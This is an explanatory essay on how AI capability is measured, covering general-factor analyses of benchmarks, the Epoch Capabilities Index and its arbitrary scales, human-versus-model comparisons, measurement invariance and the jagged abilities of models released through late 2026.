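The last period begins with OpenAI's o1 and other models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer concludes that general ability rose while every company built larger versions of the same design and fell once companies began to specialise.

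The 64% figure can't support this conclusion because it comes from only four models. In a sample that small, four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component of about 60%. The two middle periods are better evidence, since chance would rarely produce more than 64% with seven or eight models. After adding the science benchmark, Krakauer found a similar fall between those periods, from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each. But seven models are still very few, and no test confirmed a second factor in any period. When Krakauer added models one at a time without dropping earlier ones, the first component never fell below 90% on the four benchmarks.

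A fall in the correlations needn't mean that models have specialised either. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these benchmarks. When nearly every model scores above 90%, the small remaining differences come largely from luck and badly written questions, which weakens the correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before.

After the first component was removed from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as further evidence of specialisation and concludes that models gain one ability by losing some of another. However, removing the component would produce about this average even without such a trade-off. All five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in the component, so removing it is much like expressing each score relative to the model's own average.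 A model that is above its average on one benchmark must then be below it on others, and with five benchmarks the average correlation has to be about −1/4. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests two small clusters below the general factor.

### Studies that find several factors

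In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, an early study of 29 models and 27 tasks, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token) and reasoning. The factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51, so they could share a general factor, as the factors in Thurstone's data do. They describe the statistical fit as somewhat poor. Models trained to follow instructions also tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. If that training caused both differences, a single change can improve one ability and worsen another.

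Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values adjusted in training). Across 19 reasoning tasks, the average correlation between scores was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size, so size explains only part of the correlation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and their general factor, which would mean that size accounts for 29% of the differences between models on that factor. The factor could still be real even if it is linked to size. If larger networks are better at nearly everything, size is a common cause of their abilities, and researchers have looked for a common cause in people for a century without success.

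Kearns's more surprising result is that whether the models differed along one main dimension or three depended on how scores were converted into ability. When Kearns analysed the raw percentages, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained together. Kearns then converted the scores on the assumption that they follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. Three factors replaced the large one, accounting for 41%, 37% and 14% of the explained variance. Adding model size to the analysis hardly changed these figures, so the assumed curve produced the split.

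A second dimension has also appeared in larger collections. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests how well known scores can predict missing ones in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Two dimensions worked best, and 131 of the benchmarks correlated positively with the first. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, the second dimension reflects the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. When the sample included the same models in different harnesses, the first dimension's share of the variance fell from 74% to 67%, and the second accounted for 10%. Scores on such tasks therefore reflect the model and its software together.

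Epoch AI's first component accounted for about half the variance, and its second was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on the second if they were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but weak at video and very hard mathematics. The five highest-ranking models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the component was nicknamed "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents hadn't also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

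The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who design tests for AI, says the counts conflict because the population of models changes every few months and because the benchmarks cover too little of what minds can do. *BenchScope* (2026) supports the second point, noting that several studies found far fewer independent dimensions in test collections than the tests' labels suggest. The ADeLe Team adds that an ability can't show up as a factor if all models have it or all lack it, a limit that also applies to g in people.

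Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, meaning far better at some tasks than at others that look similar. The ADeLe Team thinks these two claims are inconsistent, but a general factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness usually describes how they differ from people. All models could have the same uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses and differ only in overall strength.

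The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and rates how much of each ability a task demands. The resulting profiles predicted fairly well which new tasks a model would complete. With this method, a model's score doesn't depend on which other models researchers tested, but someone has to choose the abilities, as Gardner did for his eight intelligences.

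### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI used the agreement between benchmarks to build a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in it. A plain average wouldn't work, because old models rarely take new benchmarks and new models have outgrown the old ones. The index therefore uses item response theory to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together:

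$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

- $C$ is the model's capability.
- $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty.
- $\alpha$ is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model two units above scores 88%, and a model one unit below scores 27%. If α is 2, a model one unit above scores 88%.

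This lets Epoch AI compare models that have no benchmarks in common. Suppose that α is 1 for two benchmarks and that three models have these scores.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 73% |

The middle model is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is three units harder than the easy one. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0, the old model is at −1, the middle model is at 2, and the new model is at 4, five units above the old one. With real data, a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores.

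The index's zero and unit size are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them and halving every α. A model with an index of 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one with an index of 100.

The *order* of the models is more reliable. The middle model did better than the old one on the test they both took, so any curve that rises with capability will rank it higher. The order is less certain for models with different strengths, because it depends on the mix of benchmarks. More tests of office work would have helped the Claude models that Epoch AI studied, and more tests of video would have helped OpenAI's. But most benchmarks correlate strongly with the index (the median rank correlation is 0.90), so the mix alone is unlikely to explain large differences in rank.

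### Why the index has no true intervals

In the example, the middle model is three units above the old one, and the new model is two units above the middle one. Progress seems to have slowed down. But the formula can be rewritten so that it predicts exactly the same scores and gives the opposite impression. Replace each capability C with $c = e^C$ and each difficulty D with $d = e^D$. When α is 1, the formula becomes

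$$\text{score} = \frac{c}{c + d}$$

| | Original scale | Rewritten scale |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −1 | 0.4 |
| Middle model | 2 | 7.4 |
| New model | 4 | 54.6 |

On the rewritten scale, the second step is nearly seven times as large as the first, so progress seems to have sped up. Benchmark results can't show which scale is right, because both always predict the same results. The scores support the order of the three models, but the sizes of the gaps depend on the choice of formula. Chalmers noticed the same problem in the argument for an intelligence explosion, which can succeed on one scale and fail on another.

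In the index, α varies between benchmarks, so one extra unit of capability might multiply the odds of a right answer by 2.7 on one benchmark and by 7.4 on another. A defender of the index can reply that the logistic curve isn't an arbitrary choice, because it gives the intervals a definite meaning, as in chess ratings. But that requires α to be the same for every benchmark. If it were always 1, for example, each extra unit would multiply the odds by about 2.7, whatever the difficulty.

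Even if α were always 1, the intervals would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Measuring odds is hardly a problem in chess, where being good is more or less the same as winning games, but being good at mathematics is not the same as getting a particular set of questions right. If one student gets eight out of ten questions right and another gets five, the first student's odds are four times as high, but it doesn't follow that the first is four times as good at mathematics.

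The formula also assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. If a tenth of the questions on one benchmark have wrong answers in the answer key, scores will level off near 90%, and the errors could make AI progress appear to slow in the index. Progress could also appear to accelerate if, for instance, test designers publish many new reasoning benchmarks just as developers start to train models to reason. The index would then give more weight to the ability that was improving fastest, and would rise faster even if the models' other abilities were improving at the same rate as before.

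Measures with a true zero don't solve the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ten hours is twice five hours, but if capability rose in proportion to the time horizon, going from five hours to ten would be as large an advance as all the progress in AI up to the five-hour model. Few people would describe one new release that way. Counting each doubling as an equal step is more believable, but that is also a choice of scale.

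Claims that AI capability is growing exponentially, or has stalled, require a scale on which equal steps represent equal differences in capability. Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so the size of a degree between the fixed points depended on the liquid. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that defined temperature independently of any particular liquid. No comparable theory of intelligence yet defines a unit of capability that doesn't depend on the tests used.

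## Studies that score humans and AI on the same scale

Epoch AI's index ranks AI models against one another, but it can't rank people unless they take the same tests. Some researchers have scored people and models on the same benchmarks, or scored models on a list of human abilities. Their results are the most direct evidence on whether AI ranks above humans, as long as the tests measure the same abilities in both.

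### One index or four

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, added human scores to a rebuilt version of the index and found that the human and AI results didn't fit on a single scale. Science and engineering graduates score 98% on the original ARC puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, highly skilled people answering outside their own field score 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do badly on the puzzles but well on the science questions.

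The index's formula predicts that whichever has the higher capability, people or a model, will score higher on every benchmark. A single index therefore cannot predict that people will beat a model on puzzles but lose to it on science. The Lab's one-number version avoided this conflict by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, which removed much of the evidence in people's favour.

The Lab therefore gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one:

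$$\text{score} = f + (1-f)\,\sigma\big(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - D\big)$$

- $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ are the test-taker's four abilities.
- $a_1$ to $a_4$ are how much the benchmark depends on each ability.
- $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as before.
- $f$ is the score from pure guessing, such as 25% on a test with four options.

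Two abilities are enough to rank a person above a model on one test and below it on another. Suppose the person has a puzzle ability of 2 and a science ability of −2, while the model has a puzzle ability of 0 and a science ability of 2. On a puzzle benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and no credit for guessing, the person scores 88% and the model 50%. On a four-option science test with a difficulty of 0, the person scores 34% and the model 91%.

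The nine tiers of human test-takers included average people, skilled generalists, experts in the field being tested, top performers, two levels of high-school students, and committees of average people, generalists and experts. The Lab computed the four abilities from the scores and named each one after the benchmarks that depended on it most. The results are from late August 2026.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Where the best models stood |
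|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Specialist chemistry, biology and mathematics | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks and freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC puzzles and a visual physics test | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Below people, but no recent model had taken the main tests |

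AI's lead in science is large. On one set of chemistry questions, people with doctorates in the field scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. But the Lab points out that every model on this axis since 2023 has scored above the human tiers, and nobody thinks the 2023 models were better scientists than people. These benchmarks mostly reward remembering facts from across a field.

The Lab tested whether four abilities were needed by comparing how much probability each version gave to scores left out of the fit. The four-ability version beat the one-number version by about 1,000 on a logarithmic scale (standard error 33) and a three-ability version by 191. This is strong evidence that one number loses a lot of information. Some of the improvement may come from differences among AI models, though, because even a sample without people showed some sign of a second dimension.

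The positions of the human tiers are much less certain. The Lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, about six per test-taker. With so little data, repeated runs of the program found different sets of abilities until the Lab added two assumptions. One nudged each new model in a family above the previous one. The other required experts to be at least as good as generalists on all four abilities, and committees to be at least as good as their members. The Lab therefore partly assumed the human ranking, and the assumption may not always hold, since an expert chemist might well be worse than a generalist at office software.

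Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those runs, the best models still ranked lower than the average person on fluid intelligence but were close to passing every tier on agentic tasks. These four runs fitted the data as well as the other six. Some of the human scores also come from very few people. The generalists' score in hard mathematics comes from one computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics, and the visual physics score comes from three volunteers.

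### A percentage of human ability

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide human thinking into ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each worth 10% of the total score.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
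|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three, so it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. But its overall score of 57% depends on the weights. It would be 66% if knowledge, reading and mathematics counted double, and 50% if the three memory abilities did. The weights within each ability are just as debatable, since knowledge of popular culture and current affairs counts as much as calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

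The scale also can't show that a model is better than people overall. No ability can earn more than 10%, so a model that solves problems no living mathematician can solve gets the same credit as one that has mastered school calculus. A score of 100% represents someone highly proficient at everything on the list, not an average person.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to averaging scores at all, because strength in mathematics can then hide a complete lack of memory. Fourati applied other rules for combining scores to nearly the same data.

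| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (dominated by the lowest scores) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's blend of such rules | 7% | 24% |

The 16% depends on how Fourati replaced scores of zero. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero would make the result zero. Fourati replaced zeros with one in a million, but replacing them with 1% would have given GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 39%. Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the second version of the ARC puzzles. But GPT-5's score on an easier set of puzzles would have matched a higher total.

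Harsh penalties for a single weakness also give odd results for people. Henry Molaison, the patient who could no longer form lasting memories, would score close to zero on memory storage. A strict geometric mean would put him near zero overall, despite his IQ of 112. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total, and warn that a model with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

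In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% provides little information about the best current models. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, forecast a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

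### Whether the tests measure the same thing

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human tests of intelligence or personality may not measure the same traits in AI. They give the example of a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. If it showed zero, you wouldn't conclude that the robot was dead. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls this a problem of construct equivalence, meaning whether a trait such as personality is the same thing in a model as in a person.

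The statistical condition is measurement invariance. If a person and a program have the same amount of an ability, they should have the same chance of getting any given score. In the simplest case, a score on test $i$ is

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\xi$ is the ability, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the score depends on it, $\alpha_i$ is the score expected when the ability is zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. Comparing the abilities behind two groups' scores requires $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_i$ to be the same in both. Suppose each extra unit of ability adds 10 points for people and programs alike, but people start from 50 points and programs from 70. A person and a program who both score 80 then have abilities of 3 and 1.

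Training on test material could give programs this kind of head start. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues warn in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026) that psychological tests are usually short, and that models' training data probably included them or something very similar. A model might pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by recognising the type of story. Testers can check for this by rewording the questions, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

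The same test score supports different conclusions about a person and a program. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers test applicants for specialist skills because they can assume that nearly all adults share more basic ones, such as finding their way around a cluttered room. Someone who passes a law exam almost certainly has these basic skills too, but we can't assume the same of a program that passes.

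Researchers could test for invariance by comparing the factor loadings in a sample of people with those in a sample of models, but it is unclear what would count as a representative sample of models. Sühr and colleagues note that one leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from the same few originals. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-ability index assumes invariance, because it gives each benchmark the same difficulty and weights for people and models.

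### Different questions are hard

That assumption looks doubtful when researchers compare individual questions. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models that can read both text and images with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tests included arithmetic, vocabulary, pattern puzzles and mentally rotating shapes.

More capable models were more like children in which *tests* were hard for them. Within each test, however, the correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small. The children were better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. Rotating flat shapes was easier than rotating solid ones for the children, but harder for the models.

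The mix of questions on a test can determine whether a person or a model scores higher. A child might get 90% of addition questions and 40% of fraction questions right, while a model gets 70% and 80%. The child would score higher on a test with eight addition questions and two fraction questions, by 80% to 72%, but the model would score higher if those numbers were swapped, by 78% to 50%.

Tests for adults show a similar mismatch. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared how hard questions were for language models with several human measures of difficulty, including experts' ratings. In most of the datasets, difficulty for the models had little or no correlation with the human measures.

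Tan and colleagues found that in arithmetic, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's beliefs, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, and larger models gave answers more like those of more able children. On mental rotation, all the models did about as well as guessing. A shared scale may therefore work reasonably well for some abilities and badly for others.

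### Performance and competence

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons of people and machines should distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it is capable of. A capable system can fail because of something incidental, as pigeons did in a maze that suited rats. Firestone recommended making the test conditions fairer, for example by giving machines some human limits or giving people some machine limits.

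Haznitrama and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of failure in the task where players search boxes for hidden tokens. They classed misreading the picture as a basic failure, and reopening a box already known to be empty as a failure of the ability being tested. In one version of the task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when given only pictures. When the researchers added a text description containing no new information, its score rose to 0.99. Evidently GPT-5 could keep track of the search, and much of its trouble was in reading the pictures.

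The 11 people in the study scored 0.90 on average when they had to remember their own moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the full record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. The same low score could therefore result from forgetting in a person and from misreading or poor reasoning in a model.

Competence can be used as an excuse too, because a defender can blame every failure on some condition that nobody has varied yet, as with Macphail's hypothesis about animals. Also, for many purposes, performance is what matters. A robot surgeon with an excellent grasp of anatomy still can't operate safely if it can't see the patient properly.

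### Comparisons on a named task

Despite these problems, if a person and a program do the same task under stated conditions, which one did better is a fact. A stopwatch can likewise show that a car covered a kilometre faster than a runner, even though "fitness" does not mean the same thing for both. Measurement invariance matters only when someone uses the result to compare an underlying ability.

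ARC-AGI-3 is the version of Chollet's test that uses small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The Lab's earlier four-ability index placed the best models below experts on fluid puzzles and forecast that they would catch up in spring 2027. The human players weren't experts, so Astra's result doesn't show that the forecast was too slow. But it does show that the best AI can now learn some unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people who finish them.

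ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who received the same information as the AI and had one attempt at each game. The organisers first compared AI with the second-best player on each level and later switched to the median player. That median includes only people who completed the level. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, so the human standard is higher than a typical participant's performance.

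A model's score also depends on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its earlier reasoning. The lower score is more useful for comparing Astra with other models under identical conditions, and the higher one for judging what it can do with its developer's tools.

An AI model's win over people on one task is weak evidence that it will beat them on another. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks rank AI models reliably across related tasks when the models have learned from the same data. People and AI models have not learned from the same data, so a model that beats people at one kind of puzzle may lose to them at a similar-looking one.

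## Uneven abilities of AI systems in use

People who use AI at work run into the same unevenness as people who test it. A system has a jagged profile if it is far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others that look similar. A chess program that can't translate French isn't jagged, because nobody would expect it to translate. Jagged profiles cause problems when people see a system succeed at one task and so trust it with another that looks similar.

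In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" between what AI could and couldn't do. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the related phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. By April 2025 Mollick was calling the best models "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people live and work, but so unreliable in others that it often took a human expert to find out where the models worked.

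### Consultants with and without GPT-4

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work with or without GPT-4, then the best model available. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, such as inventing a new shoe and planning its launch, consultants who had it completed about 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

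In another task that looked no harder, the consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. About 84% of those without AI got the right answer, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to. Many of those with GPT-4 evidently trusted its answer when they could have done the analysis themselves.

The researchers designed the brand task to be one that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the result shows that GPT-4's abilities had gaps but not how common those gaps were. The experiment also compared consultants who used GPT-4 with consultants who did not, and did not rank GPT-4 itself against the consultants. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its particular mistakes provide little evidence about current models.

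### Results in late 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. It also took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check every step, a process called formalisation. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the model had a proof to work from.

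AI does less well at ordinary paid work, although it is improving very quickly. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 a year later. Fable still falls short on most projects, but the standard is strict, and a second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fail to meet it some of the time too.

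OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working without human help, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that these two figures cover 1 August to 18 October. For October alone, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that the rise may partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand to agents.

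The gap between 79% and 25% shows that the agents' abilities are uneven, but their profile might still have roughly the same shape as a person's if engineers also find serving code much harder than watching a training run. Showing that the profile is jagged would require people's success rates on the same tasks.

### What Fable still gets wrong

Mollick (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of the remaining gaps in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they could do on a computer, and he considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that definition. The model still falls well behind people in some areas, but simple errors and made-up facts are no longer the main reasons.

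One test was to recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable built a website with material on each of the 35 major works on the reading list and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick found no major errors and thinks the work would have taken people months. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the second turned into a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, Fable produced confident readings that did not take into account what Auden had said. Fable could fix each problem in minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

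Mollick also asked Fable to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and designed a service that tells equipment salespeople about parks and water projects before they go out to bid. He would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan. He stopped the experiment before finding out whether Fable could run the business, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them poor service.

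Mollick's account is one enthusiastic user's report on tasks he chose himself. He isn't sure the dull website reveals a weakness in the AI, since it could also reflect a difference in taste or a vague request. But OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. In an earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

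### Training on what can be checked

Mathematical results are easier to check than matters of taste. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, so something has to judge its attempts. A computer can check a formalised proof automatically, as often as the developer likes, but only a person can judge whether a poetry course is a pleasure to read, and people may disagree.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue more broadly in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI progresses fastest where training data and measures of success are plentiful, and stalls where these are scarce. Text records what people concluded but usually not how they noticed a mistake or decided to change their approach, so a model trained on this text can miss those steps.

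This fits the contrast between a proof and a poetry course, but OpenAI's figures suggest that other factors matter too. A developer can automatically test whether much serving code runs, gives the right output and is fast enough, yet agents still failed at three quarters of those tasks. Checkable answers make it possible to train on a task, but the task can still be difficult.

### Uneven pressure in training

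Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to derive jaggedness mathematically. Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps, and each step improves some abilities more than others. They define the share of a step's pressure that falls on ability $i$ as

$$E_i = \frac{|\langle \nabla C_i,\, g\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle \nabla C_j,\, g\rangle|}$$

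- $C_i$ is the level of ability $i$, and $\nabla C_i$ is the direction of change in the parameters that would raise it fastest.
- $g$ is the gradient of the training objective, which determines the direction of the step.
- $\langle \nabla C_i, g\rangle$ is large when the step moves ability $i$ a lot and zero when the step leaves it alone.

Jaggedness is then the variance across abilities in their total gains from training. If two abilities gain 1 and 9 points, the mean gain is 5 and the jaggedness is 16. If both gain 5 points, the jaggedness is zero.

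Shu and Wei's main theorem is that uneven pressure over a training run guarantees uneven gains, apart from a small error that depends on the step size. But the proof has a gap. Suppose training first puts one unit of pressure on mathematics, when each unit brings two points, and later puts two units on writing, when each unit brings one point. Both abilities gain two points, so the jaggedness is zero even though the pressure was uneven. Their assumptions allow this case. The conclusion would follow if they also assumed that a unit of pressure brings the same gain throughout training.

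A second theorem shows that, with a fixed training budget, putting more pressure on one ability lowers the minimum gain that the theory guarantees for the others. Their actual gains needn't fall, because abilities can share parts of the network, so a training step that improves one can also improve another. This sharing is one possible explanation for the positive correlations among models' benchmark scores.

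The definition also compares an AI's gains only with one another, not with human abilities, and somebody has to put those gains in comparable units. A model whose abilities all grew equally could therefore still be far above people at arithmetic and below them at planning. The theory is more useful for its predictions. It predicts that making a model larger while keeping a narrow objective will improve it broadly but leave some unevenness, and that adding explicit objectives for neglected abilities, such as planning, will revive them.

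### A small network with a hidden weakness

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) produced jaggedness in networks small enough to examine completely. The networks predicted rounds of a game in which each round places four weights in five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters. A high total turns a switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The switch sets the odds for the next round, so predicting well requires reading the first slot correctly and remembering earlier rounds.

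The networks' predictions were almost perfect on ordinary games. But Tsiokos also constructed sequences to make them fail, and in the worst cases their probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points, as large an error as mistaking "on" for "off". The networks misread boards mostly when the first slot's total was close to a cutoff between categories.

Tsiokos then used a simple statistical model to test which totals could be recovered from the networks' internal states. It recovered the first slot's exact total 97 to 98% of the time but each of the other totals only 5 to 10% of the time. The networks had learned the part of the arithmetic that their task rewarded and little of the rest. When Tsiokos trained a network on the totals as well and fed its answers into the prediction, misreadings became 1.3 to 17 times rarer. Some errors remained even when the networks received the exact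 totals, so incomplete arithmetic was only part of the cause.

This clearly shows that a good average can hide large errors in rare cases. The networks had only a few dozen units and learned one artificial game. Tsiokos leaves open whether large models fail for the same reason.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

Mineault and colleagues think several missing abilities contribute to jaggedness. Mollick's experience best fits a lack of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own work and changing course when it goes wrong. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising chess positions with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but usually included illegal positions. In one case the model had already loaded chess software that could have caught the error but didn't use it to do so.

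Researchers have also looked for signs of a missing ability in how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a system has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. The tasks it completes 80% of the time are then about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. A lower ratio means the risk falls as the work goes on, as it would if the system were catching its own errors. The ratio has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, and it is 0.04 for people.

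The table applies these ratios to three workers who each succeed at half of 16-hour tasks. The last column also assumes that success rates follow a Weibull curve, a standard choice for such data.

| | Ratio | Length completed 80% of the time | Success on 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.32 | about 5 hours | 0.1% |
| Leading models | 0.2 | about 3 hours | 3% |
| People | 0.04 | 38 minutes | 21% |

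The model is more reliable than the person on short tasks and less reliable on very long ones, but an evaluator who reported only the halfway point would score them as equal.

The human ratio may not reflect metacognition, though. Suppose some of the people in the data know the subject well and almost never fail, while others don't and fail early. The success rate would drop steeply at first and then level off as tasks got longer, even if nobody corrected a mistake. Researchers would need to test the same person on many tasks of different lengths to separate the two explanations.

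The length of task that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a 240-fold increase, while the ratio hardly changed. Models make far fewer mistakes per hour, but they don't seem to have become much better at recovering from them.

### Whether the gaps will close

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a commentary by Downes (2026) on Mollick's post, quotes Mollick wondering, "a bit anxiously", how long the jagged phase will last. Some people expect it to end with AI ahead of humans at everything people care about. AI would then rank above humans under any of the rival formulas, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about them would no longer affect the ranking.

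The pace of recent improvement supports this side. In an interview with Sana Labs, the standard example of a gap was a chatbot that had only just learned to count the r's in "strawberry" when AI could already win gold at the mathematics Olympiad. In *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, Mollick (2026) saw improvement on every task he tried with the first Fable model, released in June. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) writes that one weak step can stop AI from automating a whole process, so fixing that step can suddenly make the rest possible. The jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index might partly reflect such fixes.

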